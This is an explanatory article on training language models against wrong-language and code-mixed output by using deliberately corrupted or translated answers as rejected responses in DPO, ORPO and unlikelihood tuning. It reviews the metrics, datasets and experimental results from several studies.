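# Corrupted answers as rejected responses: teaching language models to avoid wrong-language and code-mixed output

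## What is a rejected response, and why make one by damaging a good answer?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. An algorithm takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjusts the model so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Developers mostly use it to make models more helpful or less harmful, but they can also use it to stop a model from slipping into a language the user did not ask for. They don't have to collect the worse answers for this purpose, because a short program can make them by putting foreign words into a good answer or replacing it with a version in the wrong language.

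### Tokens, probabilities and pairs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (In some scripts a single character can take several tokens.) Given a prompt and the part of the answer written so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. A setting called temperature controls how far the pick may stray from the likeliest token, and at high temperatures foreign words turn up more often. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field:

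$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})\times\cdots\times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so the formulas below use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

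Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains only on prompts paired with good answers. At each position, SFT raises the probability of the good answer's token. Since the probabilities at a position must add up to one, the other tokens together lose what that token gains. But the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) treats those other tokens alike, so if the good answer is in Korean, an English word is treated the same as a Korean synonym.

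Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the preferred answers from a collection of rated dialogues. The probability of the answers that raters had liked less, which were not used in training, rose along with that of the preferred answers and was sometimes higher. Presumably the two kinds of answer share so much (topic, format, most of their vocabulary) that a model cannot learn to produce one without also becoming more likely to produce the other.

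Preference tuning trains a model on triples: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ that the model should prefer, and a rejected response $y_l$ that it should make less likely. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". In the recipe from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a developer samples two answers from the SFT model and people mark the one they like better, thereby rejecting the other. The term "rejected response" is now used even when nobody has made such a choice. A sampled rejection comes from the model being trained, while a constructed rejection is made artificially, usually by corrupting or translating the chosen response. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for training data in general, calling learning from the model's own current output on-policy and learning from text supplied from outside off-policy.

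*Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a constructed pair. The prompt is a request in Korean for the best tips for preparing for a trip. The chosen response gives three tips in Korean: take enough snacks and water, plan the route ahead, and pack light but bring a jacket, hat and gloves. The rejected response gives the same three tips in English. Both the advice and the English are fine, so it is a bad answer only because the question was in Korean.

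### What the two losses do with a pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, first measures how far the probability of each response has moved from a reference:

$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then minimises a loss that depends on the difference between the two responses of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

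The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. The fraction in $r(y)$ divides a response's current probability by its probability under the reference model, so its logarithm is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference; Lee and colleagues used 0.1. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all triples in the dataset, and the minus sign is there because training minimizes the loss.

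The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. It falls if the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely. It also falls if both become less likely but the rejected one drops further.

At the first training step, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms in the formula are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it relative to the reference. This weight starts at one half for every pair, so an absurd rejected response that the model would never have written initially counts as much as one it would be likely to write.

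Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues, does without the frozen copy. It begins with a length-normalised probability, which for a response of $m$ tokens is

$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

$P_\theta$ is therefore a kind of average probability per token (the geometric mean), and a long response does not score lower merely for being long. From it ORPO forms the odds, $P/(1-P)$. Written out in one line, as in *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of such methods, the loss is

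$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is plain SFT on the chosen response. The second is small when the odds of the chosen response are well above those of the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. Lee and colleagues used 0.1 and called it $\beta$, but it has a different role from the $\beta$ in DPO.

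Suppose, for illustration, that the average probability per token is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.2 for the rejected one. The odds are then 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and the logistic function of $\log 4$ is 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the second term adds about 0.02 to the loss, while the SFT term adds 0.69. Differentiating the loss at these values gives a weight of 1.04 on raising the log-probability of the chosen response and 0.025 on lowering that of the rejected one, a ratio of roughly forty to one. Hong and colleagues intended this imbalance, and describe a weak penalty on the rejected response and a strong signal for the chosen one. When an ORPO-trained model behaves well, SFT on the good answers is therefore the first explanation to rule out.

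### Language confusion, and how to count it

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "language confusion" in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* for output that is wholly or partly in a language the user did not want. They demonstrate it in their own prose by writing "a jarring user 经验", with the Chinese word for "experience" in place of the English one. This is word-level confusion, but a model can also write some lines in the wrong language or answer an Arabic question entirely in English.

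Code-switching, by contrast, is the normal mixing of languages by bilingual people, who may want a model to do the same. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, study prompts such as "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", an English question with the Korean words for "warm-up set" and "exercise". They assume the user expects a reply in English, the language that supplies the grammar. Users named the language they wanted in only 45 of 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English. Whether a foreign word is an error therefore depends on what the user expects, which the text alone does not always show. Text is called code-mixed whether the mixing is an error, code-switching or done artificially.

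Researchers measure errors with WPR, LPR and RPR, which are roughly the shares of words, of lines or sentences, and of whole responses that are in the right language. The exact definitions differ between the papers that matter most here, including *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method that acts on single tokens.

| | Marchisio and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Choo and colleagues |
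|---|---|---|---|
| WPR | Share of responses with no wrong-language word, leaving out responses that already failed on a line | Share of all tokens that are Korean | Share of all words with no character from a wrong language |
| LPR | Share of responses in which every line is in the right language | Share of sentences in which at least 90% of tokens are Korean | Not used |
| RPR | Not used | Not used | Share of responses without a single wrong-language word |

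Both later groups cite the 2024 paper for their WPR, but they measure something different. Marchisio and colleagues count responses, so one stray word makes a whole response fail, while the later groups count tokens or words, so one stray word in a long answer barely changes the score. For example, before any extra training, the models that Choo and colleagues tested had a WPR of 99.92% and an RPR of 96.68%, so fewer than one word in a thousand was wrong, but about one response in thirty contained such a word.

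Two sample answers from Lee and colleagues show that their two measures, WPR and LPR, can rank answers differently. One answer, about the poles of a battery, is in Korean but has English terms such as "polarity" and "starting point" in every sentence. Its WPR is 0.8 and its LPR is zero. The other explains in Korean why coffee rises when someone shakes it with sugar and creamer, then switches to English for its last two sentences. Its WPR is only 0.5, but its LPR is 0.6 because the sentences before the switch contain no English.

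The detectors also miss some errors. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the word-level test of 2024 looks only for English dictionary words. Choo and colleagues show a Korean answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contains Ukrainian words, which that test would miss. Papers also differ in how they treat English. Choo and colleagues report one set of results that treats English as neutral, since abbreviations and technical terms belong in many languages, and another that counts any English as an error. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) uses a different measure, which averages error rates response by response. Percentages from different papers therefore should not be compared without checking what each one counts.

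The Language Confusion Benchmark, collected by Marchisio and colleagues, covers 15 languages and has two kinds of prompts. Monolingual prompts expect an answer in the language they are written in, while cross-lingual prompts ask in English for an answer in another language. Llama 3 70B Instruct, a leading open model of early 2024, passed the line-level test on 46% of monolingual prompts and on none of the Korean ones. In the same table, its successor Llama 3.1 passed on 99% of monolingual prompts but only 81% of cross-lingual ones. These results are now out of date, but the benchmark is still used as a test, for instance in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), a study of how models learn from examples in the prompt.

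In 2026, Choo and colleagues found a wrong-language word in about 3% of responses from four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, or in 37% if any English counted as wrong-language. Larger models do better when the prompt names the language to answer in. All five that Oh and colleagues tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were close to perfect in this case. When the prompt mixed languages and the models had to infer which one to use, between 61% and 86% of responses were in the expected language.

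### Why build the bad answer?

One argument for constructing rejected responses is that ordinary training, including SFT, does nothing to penalise language confusion. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is partly why models confuse languages. They took saved copies of two model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, from successive points in pretraining (the first long stage, on bulk text) and measured the loss on clean Korean answers and on code-mixed versions. Both losses fell steadily, and in OLMo2 the gap between them did not widen, even in the larger models. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because a code-mixed answer is still mostly Korean, so the loss on it should fall as a model gets better at Korean, whether or not the model has learned to avoid mixing. The gap is more informative than the fall. The results also come from pretraining, and training on a few thousand good Korean answers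 might cure the confusion without any bad ones. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on tools for reading and steering a model's internal activity, also argues that SFT supplies no explicit signal against switching, though the rates of unwanted switching it reports after SFT alone were already below 1%.

A better argument for constructing rejections is that these errors are too rare to collect efficiently by sampling. In *Qwen-Scope*, an 8-billion-parameter model slipped into Chinese in 0.96% of its responses after ordinary SFT, and into Russian in 0.16%. The datasets of Lee and colleagues hold about 10,000 triples each. At those rates, a developer would have to generate about a million responses to collect that many rejections with stray Chinese, and more than six million for Russian. Harder prompts and higher temperatures would raise the yield, but the errors would then come from conditions that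 users seldom create. Constructing a rejection takes one call to a translation service, or none if the text already exists in two languages.

The label is also certain, at least as far as language is concerned. People who compare two sampled answers disagree, and Lee and colleagues point out that language models are still unreliable judges and that simple rules cannot tell a real slip from a legitimate abbreviation. Someone who puts English into an entirely Korean answer doesn't need a judge, because they know which version has the error. But the rejected response may well be better written. In the travel example, the Korean text comes from a collection translated from English, so the rejected response is probably the original and the chosen one the translation.

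Damaging a good answer also gives the builder control over what the model learns from the pair. Two sampled answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy and layout, and the model can learn from any of these differences. In a constructed pair, the builder chooses the difference. Token injection, for example, inserts foreign words at random positions in a correct answer and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. Choo and colleagues object that a loss computed over the whole response then lowers the probability of the correct words as well as the foreign ones.

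*Qwen-Scope* addresses endless repetition, a fault as rare as stray languages. It first tried steering a model's internal activity to produce better answers for training, but steering could not produce correct reasoning over several steps, and it threatened the fluency of the text. So it used steering to produce deliberately bad answers instead. The paper argues that undesirable behaviour is easier to induce than good behaviour, and that clumsy text does no harm when the model is learning to avoid it. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second holds only if the model learns to avoid the intended fault, and when a rejected response is clumsy as well as wrong, the model may learn to avoid the clumsiness instead, because that is easier.

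A rejected response made by damaging a good answer contains the error its builder thought of, which may not be the error the model makes. Training would then lower the probability of text the model would never have written, while the errors users actually see could remain.

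## How is a good answer turned into a bad one?

A builder can corrupt a few words of a good answer or all of them. The builder can also keep the answer and corrupt the prompt, so that the answer is now in the wrong language.

### Foreign words at random positions

Lee and colleagues built their token-injected set from KoAlpaca, a collection of Korean instructions and answers modelled on Stanford's English Alpaca set. They kept only answers written entirely in Korean, so every chosen response had a WPR and an LPR of 1, and they cleaned up stray whitespace. To make each rejected response, a program picked words at random, translated them into English or Chinese with Google Translate, and inserted the translations at random word positions.

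The paper doesn't specify whether "inject" means adding a foreign word between the Korean words or replacing a Korean word with it, or how many foreign words each answer contains. With the languages reversed for an English reader, an addition would be "take enough snacks 간식 and water" and a replacement would be "take enough 간식 and water". Deleting the Korean word repairs the first sentence, but in the second, a reader who doesn't know Korean can't tell what to take besides water.

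Lee and colleagues built another dataset in the same paper to test models on data they had not trained on. It comes from HC3, a corpus of questions with answers by people and by ChatGPT. For this dataset, they specify that the program picks eight Korean words at random and replaces them with English or Chinese translations. This suggests that the KoAlpaca program may have replaced words in the same way, but that is a guess.

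Because the number of foreign words is fixed at eight, the damage depends on the length of the answer. A 20-word answer ends up with a WPR of 0.60, and a 200-word answer with a WPR of 0.96. If the longer answer has twenty sentences of ten words and no sentence receives more than one foreign word, every sentence is at least 90% Korean and the LPR is 1. Lee and colleagues treat scores above 0.9 as a sign of a mostly monolingual answer, a cutoff that a native speaker chose after reading many samples. Some of their deliberately confused answers could therefore pass as mostly monolingual.

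The paper's main text also describes the HC3 rejections inconsistently. It first calls them entirely English, then compares the models' loss on the original Korean answers with their loss on "code-mixed (rejected)" responses from the same set. An appendix explains most of the discrepancy. Each HC3 record has a Korean prompt, a Korean answer, an English answer and a version of the Korean answer with the eight replacements. The loss comparison presumably used the last of these, but the paper doesn't specify.

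### Four foreign words in twenty

An example shows how much the wording matters. A Korean answer has two sentences of ten words each, and each word counts as one token. The answer is corrupted with three foreign words in the first sentence and one in the second.

If the four words are inserted, the answer grows to 24 words, 20 of them Korean, so its WPR is 20/24, or 0.83. The first sentence is 10/13 Korean and fails the 90% threshold, while the second is 10/11 Korean and passes. If the four words replace Korean words instead, the answer stays at 20 words and its WPR is 16/20, or 0.80. The second sentence is then exactly 90% Korean and still passes.

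| Corruption | Words | Korean share, first sentence | Korean share, second sentence | WPR | LPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Four inserted, three and one | 24 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Four replaced, three and one | 20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Four replaced, two and two | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Full translation | varies | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

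Moving one foreign word from the first sentence to the second doesn't change the WPR but lowers the LPR from 0.5 to zero, so a corruption rate alone isn't enough to describe a dataset.

### The whole answer in another language

Lee and colleagues took their whole-answer pairs from a Korean translation of OIG, an English collection of instructions and responses. The translation has over 210,000 entries. Each Korean answer became the chosen response, and its English counterpart became the rejected one. They then dropped every pair whose chosen response contained anything but Korean, every duplicate instruction, and every pair in which the ratio of the two lengths fell outside the range 0.4 to 2.0.

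The length filter presumably catches answers that lost or gained a part in translation. The paper doesn't specify the unit of length, and the unit matters. In the travel example, the Korean answer has about 25 words and the English one about 45, a ratio of 0.56. But the Korean answer could easily be longer in tokens, because a tokenizer built mainly for English may split one Korean syllable into several pieces.

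Lee and colleagues trained their SFT and ORPO models on this OIG set. The errors in the token-injected KoAlpaca set look more like the stray words that annoy users, but the paper reports no model trained on it. So the paper's results are evidence about rejecting answers written entirely in English.

*Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (2024) had already used whole-answer pairs to train DictaLM 2.0, a model for Hebrew and English. About 10% of the model's DPO data consisted of conversations in which the chosen and rejected answers were identical except for language. These conversations came from both the Hebrew and the English parts of the SFT data, because the model was meant to reply in whichever of the two languages the prompt used. All of the OIG pairs, by contrast, have a Korean prompt and a Korean chosen response.

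### Global and partial translation

A language model can also corrupt the answers. Nguyen, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs*, worked on models that transcribe recorded speech. Their speakers mix English and Mandarin, so the correct transcript is mixed as well. The chosen response is therefore code-mixed and most of the rejected ones are in a single language, which reverses the usual roles.

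The researchers first looked at what went wrong in existing models. Some transcripts left out one of the languages, some translated it into the other, and some contained invented or repeated text. One model wrote "ah month" about 250 times. To imitate the translation errors, the researchers gave correct transcripts to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and had it corrupt them in one of two ways. In global translation, which accounts for 80% of the rejected responses, the model put the whole transcript into one language. For example, it translated the English question "What grade are you?" at the start of a mostly Chinese transcript into Chinese. In partial translation, the other 20%, it changed only a short span, so that "It's so boring and dull" became "It's so 无聊 and dull".

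The 80/20 split reflects what Nguyen and colleagues saw in the untrained models, where full translation was the more common error. The recipe is therefore partly based on real behaviour, unlike random injection. They still list the artificial rejections as a limitation, because the errors may be distributed differently from the models' own. Oh and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling both responses from the model itself.

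Most of the chosen transcripts in the speech study are partly artificial as well, because 86% of the roughly 100,000 pairs come from recordings that Nguyen and colleagues made by joining English and Chinese clips end to end. The language in these recordings changes between clips and hardly ever inside a sentence. A partial translation of such a transcript puts a Chinese word into the middle of an English sentence, so the model could learn from these pairs that switching languages inside a sentence is a mistake. The remaining 14% come from real conversations, many with natural switches inside sentences, and should partly counteract this.

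### A correct answer to the wrong request

An older method leaves the answer unchanged and changes the requested language instead. In *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used translation models that receive a tag for the language they should translate into. For example, the Chinese greeting 早上好 is paired with its English translation, "good morning", and the tag for English. To make a negative example, a program might replace the English tag with the German one. "Good morning" is still a faithful translation, but it is now in the wrong language. The program picks the wrong tag at random from all the languages in the dataset except the source and the target.

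Training then raises the probability of the translation under the right tag, as in SFT, and lowers it under the wrong one. For the lowering, Zan and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss, which for each token is

$$-\log\big(1-P(y_t \mid x, \tilde{\ell}, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence and $\tilde{\ell}$ the wrong tag. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 under the wrong tag adds 2.3 to the loss. One with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The penalty therefore falls mainly on wrong-language text that the model might actually produce.

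During training, a translation model is always given earlier words in the correct language. In use, it continues from its own earlier words, some of which may be in the wrong language. Zan and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations of 200 sentences. When the language tag matched the text, the languages formed separate clusters. When the text was in the wrong language, the clusters remained for language pairs the model had trained on but disappeared for pairs it had not. They concluded that the tag loses its influence once wrong-language words have appeared. They therefore chose negative examples with mismatched tags, which put the model in the same situation during training.

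*Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning* (Zan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a general language model, but swaps the instruction instead of a tag. In one example, a German sentence about a Wi-Fi doorbell is paired with its English translation, and the instruction to translate from German to English is changed to ask for English to Chinese. This second stage of training took only 100 steps, with eight examples in each.

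In 2023 the wrong tag changed only the target language. The new version can also misdescribe the source, as in the doorbell example, where the swapped instruction labels the German input as English. A model could learn to spot that mismatch and ignore the language of the output.

These methods compare the same response under two prompts, rather than two responses to one prompt as DPO and ORPO do. Because the response doesn't change, the model cannot use its length, fluency or script to tell when it is a bad answer, and has to use how it relates to the prompt. The Hebrew and English pairs of DictaLM 2.0 have nearly the same effect within ordinary DPO, because each language is right in some pairs and wrong in others.

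Its successor, *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), alters the prompt for a different purpose. When a search result was in a foreign language, the model tended to continue in that language, so the developers sampled responses with an added instruction about the final language, then deleted the instruction from the training pair.

### What gives the bad answer away

Even in a constructed pair, the two responses can differ in ways the builder did not intend. *DynaCF* (2026) addresses this problem in reward models, which score answers for use in later training and may rely on formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. The method rewrites the chosen response to remove a suspected feature while keeping the content, then checks whether its lead over the rejected response shrinks or reverses. Someone who builds corrupted answers could run the same check on a tuned model. The features to test for depend on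 how the corrupted answers were made.

When the corruption rate is high, the model can spot the rejected response from any one of many foreign words. In a full translation, the first word is enough. A low rate is closer to an occasional slip but may leave the model less to learn from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO lacks a learning signal when chosen and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution. This doesn't establish a minimum rate, because one Chinese word in a Korean answer changes little of the text but may make the sentence far less probable under the model.

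Replacing words at random puts foreign words where a bilingual speaker would be unlikely to use them. To make its mixtures of Hindi and English realistic, *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of factual errors, replaced only content words such as nouns and verbs. It left pronouns, conjunctions and other function words in Hindi because swapping them makes the mixture unnatural. Korean adds another difficulty because it attaches grammatical markers to the ends of nouns. In 물품이 ("supplies"), the last syllable marks the noun as the subject. A program that replaces the whole word with "supplies" loses the marker, and the model can then reject the sentence for its broken grammar rather than for the foreign word.

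Choosing positions at random also scatters the foreign words. Four words picked at random from twenty form an average of 3.4 runs of about 1.2 words each. In the Korean-English mixtures that a language model wrote for *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (2024), the English runs were longer, averaging 2.2 words, and were often nouns. A model trained on scattered single words could learn to avoid those but still produce a well-formed English phrase in the middle of a Korean sentence.

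If the rejected response is always in English, a model can fit the data equally well by learning to avoid English or by learning to answer in the language of the prompt. The OIG pairs contain no English questions, so training on them would not penalise a model for answering English questions in Korean. The KoAlpaca set mixes English and Chinese injections, which adds more kinds of error, but the correct language is still always Korean.

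The language of the prompt matters too. *CroCo* (2026) tuned EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, on pairs whose chosen and rejected responses were in different languages, and varied only the language of the prompt. Prompts in the language of the chosen response worked best, and scores rose or stayed the same in every language except Italian. Scores fell in most languages, by as much as 4.7 points in French, when prompts were in the language of the rejected response or randomly in either language. These scores measure general ability, so they show that a mismatched prompt can reduce it but are only weak evidence about language confusion.

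Lee and colleagues removed every chosen response that wasn't purely Korean, so a rule that looks for a Latin letter or a Chinese character would sort their pairs almost perfectly without using the text's meaning. The rule would also accept English words written in Korean letters, such as 재킷 ("jacket") in the chosen response of the travel example. One of the 2023 test sets from Zan and colleagues covered English, Dutch, Italian and Romanian. All four use the Latin alphabet, so a model had to tell them apart by their words and spelling.

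Replacing a word with its translation preserves the answer's meaning, at least in principle, while a random foreign word destroys it, so the model can learn to reject the answer as nonsense. Pretraining results suggest that this difference affects what models learn. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese text in which a language model had translated some words and sentences. Given a sentence in English or Chinese, the best of these models picked out its translation from 997 candidates by internal similarity 61% of the time, against 5.5% for models trained on unmixed text. Training on a "word salad", made by swapping about 35% of the longer words for random foreign ones (or inserting them, in Chinese text), produced no such alignment between translations. Preference tuning may work differently, but these results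 are a reason not to assume that any foreign word will work.

Translating one word at a time can also lose the meaning. The Korean word 배 can mean a pear, a boat or a belly, and a translator given only that word has to guess. A language model that reads the full sentence, as in the speech study, has the context it needs, but it could also rephrase something it should have left alone. Rooryck and colleagues checked their mixed text with a program and asked bilingual speakers to read samples. The preparation steps that Lee and colleagues list for KoAlpaca test whether the chosen response is clean, but not whether the injected words make sense.

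**Length.** Insertion makes every rejected response longer than its partner, by four words in the example above, so the rule "shorter is better" picks the right response in every pair. Replacing words one for one avoids this, though the number of tokens can still change. Full translation can make the response longer or shorter, depending on the two languages and the tokenizer, and a length-ratio filter such as 0.4 to 2.0 removes only the extreme cases. If nearly every English answer has more words than the Korean one, as in the travel example, the English answer will still usually be longer in the pairs that pass the filter.

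## Do models trained against corrupted answers stop using the wrong language?

In most tests they do, but in the most direct test, on Korean answers, models improved just as much when they trained on the good answers alone.

### Translation between languages the model never saw paired

The first evidence for constructed negative examples came from translation. In 2023, Zan and colleagues tested their method, which swaps the language tag, on 40 translation directions that were missing from the training data. For example, a model trained on Chinese-English and English-French pairs might have to translate Chinese into French. Models often write English instead.

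Zan and colleagues added a short stage after the models' main training that combined SFT on correct pairs with the unlikelihood loss on wrongly tagged ones. On three of the four test sets, a comparison model got the same number of extra steps on correct pairs only, so the negative examples should account for any difference. An automatic detector counted translations in the wrong language. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measured how closely the wording matched a human translation.

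| Test set | Wrong language, comparison model | Wrong language, with negative examples | Human translations the detector flagged | BLEU, comparison model | BLEU, with negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT-4 | 19.2% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 11.9 | 15.9 |
| OPUS-100 | 93.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% | 3.9 | 15.0 |
| WMT-5 | 62.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| TED | 23.2% | 8.4% | 2.9% | 6.2 | 7.5 |

The detector flagged some of the human translations too, so the 2.5% on IWSLT-4 is about as low as it could go. From Chinese to French, in the WMT-5 set, the wrong-language rate fell from 99.5% to 1.0%. The extra stage for WMT-5 took 0.8 GPU-hours, against 276 for the original training. In directions that the models had trained on, average BLEU changed by no more than 0.2 points. (The paper's text gives the OPUS-100 gain as 14.6 BLEU points, but its table gives 11.1. The 14.6 may be the wrong-language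 percentage from the same table, copied by mistake.)

Training this way for too long lowered translation quality, which a language detector doesn't measure. In a run of 10,000 steps on OPUS-100, the wrong-language rate dropped early and then levelled off. BLEU peaked at about 2,000 steps and declined after 3,000, although it stayed above its starting point. Zan and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the negative examples.

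The 2024 version of the method, in which Zan and colleagues swapped the written instruction instead of a tag, gave similar results on LLaMA-7B. After SFT on translation data, the model used the wrong language in 92.5% of its translations on one benchmark. Another 100 training steps with swapped instructions reduced this to 0.3%. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 41.9% to 12.0%. About three quarters of the remaining wrong-language translations were from English to Japanese, where the rate only fell from 96.9% to 88.6%. The other nine directions averaged 3.5%. Zan and colleagues think the cause may be LLaMA's vocabulary, which handles non-Western languages poorly.

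This comparison is a little weaker than the one from 2023, because the baseline got no extra training steps after the first stage. Simply moving the instruction from before the source sentence to after it also halved the wrong-language rate on the first benchmark, to 46.1%, without any negative examples. Translations in the right language can still be bad, and BLEU on that benchmark rose only from 0.9 to 6.1.

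When the weight on the unlikelihood loss was above 0.04, the model rarely used the wrong language, but above 0.3, a learned measure of translation quality dropped from 42.2 to 38.8. To check for side effects, Zan and colleagues trained on a mixture of translation and general instructions. Wrong-language output fell from 47.1% to 4.8%, and GPT-4 preferred the model's general answers to a reference model's 43.3% of the time, down from 45.4%.

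In the 2023 experiments on IWSLT-4, OPUS-100 and WMT-5, negative examples had an advantage that they may not have elsewhere. Every correct training pair had English on one side, so further SFT would never have shown the model a Chinese sentence with its French translation. The SFT data for a Korean chatbot, by contrast, already contain good Korean answers to Korean questions.

### Korean answers from two small models

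Lee and colleagues used ORPO to train SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo2-7B, two open models already tuned to follow instructions, on Korean prompts with Korean chosen responses and English rejected ones. Before and after this training, the models answered the same 1,000 prompts three times each at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2.

The largest change was in OLMo2 at a temperature of 1.2. Its average LPR (here the share of sentences that are at least 90% Korean) rose from 0.304 to 0.988, and its average WPR (the share of Korean tokens) rose from 0.680 to 0.996. However, that temperature makes the original model unusually erratic. At 0.7, the original model's average LPR was already 0.938, and ORPO raised it to 0.999. The improvement at 0.7 is still worthwhile, since the share of responses with an LPR above 0.9 rose from 71.2% to 99.7%.

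Lee and colleagues tested whether this training reduced the models' knowledge using HAE-RAE, a set of multiple-choice questions in Korean on general knowledge, history, loanwords and rare vocabulary. They found no significant loss of accuracy after either SFT or ORPO. They left out harder reasoning tests because the models were small and the training data limited. Choo and colleagues object that testing only question answering leaves the effect on other abilities largely unknown. Multiple-choice questions also require hardly any writing, so they can't show whether the models' Korean answers became duller, shorter or less accurate. WPR and LPR can't show this either, since a fluent but wrong answer in Korean can still get a perfect score.

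Both measures would also give a perfect score to a model that had learned to answer every question in Korean, including questions in English.

### Did the rejected answers make the difference?

An appendix to the same paper has results for SFT and DPO. The table gives the percentage of responses with an LPR above 0.9.

| Training | SmolLM2, 0.7 | SmolLM2, 1.0 | SmolLM2, 1.2 | OLMo2, 0.7 | OLMo2, 1.0 | OLMo2, 1.2 |
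|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 88.5 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 46.0 | 0.5 |
| SFT | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 96.8 |
| DPO | 92.3 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 89.4 | 52.1 |
| ORPO | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 96.8 |

SFT used the same Korean prompts and answers as ORPO, without the rejected responses, and its results are practically identical. In most columns this could be a ceiling effect, because a method can't improve much on 99.8%. But OLMo2 at 1.2 had room for improvement, and about 3% of responses still failed after either method. On the averages for that setting, SFT was slightly ahead, with an LPR of 0.992 against 0.988 for ORPO.

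The experiment could have missed a small benefit, though it gives no positive evidence of one. Each percentage is based on 3,000 responses, so near 97% its standard error is about 0.3 points, or somewhat more because the three responses to each prompt are not independent. A true difference of less than about one point between SFT and ORPO would therefore be hard to detect, but one point would matter when so few errors remain.

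These results also count against the suspicion of Lee and colleagues that models mix languages partly because ordinary training never penalises mixing. SFT doesn't penalise mixing either, except by making the good answer more likely, and a few hundred steps of ORPO did no better. A simpler explanation is that these models had seen few Korean answers to Korean prompts. (Another possibility, which doesn't exclude this one, is that the ORPO run was mostly SFT anyway, given the small weight on its penalty.)

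Lee and colleagues report one result in which ORPO is clearly ahead of SFT. They measured each model's loss on original Korean answers from the held-out HC3 set and on the corresponding rejected responses, which they describe as code-mixed. After ORPO, the loss was higher on the rejected responses, by 0.84 in SmolLM2 and 4.68 in OLMo2, the widest gaps of any method. If the loss is the usual average per token, a token of the rejected text was on average 2.3 times less likely than one of the original in SmolLM2, and about 108 times less likely in OLMo2.

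So the penalty did change the models. But the gap measures the probability a model assigns to prepared text, while WPR and LPR measure what the model writes. SFT produced smaller gaps but equally clean Korean, and the clean Korean matters more to anyone who wants a model to write in one language.

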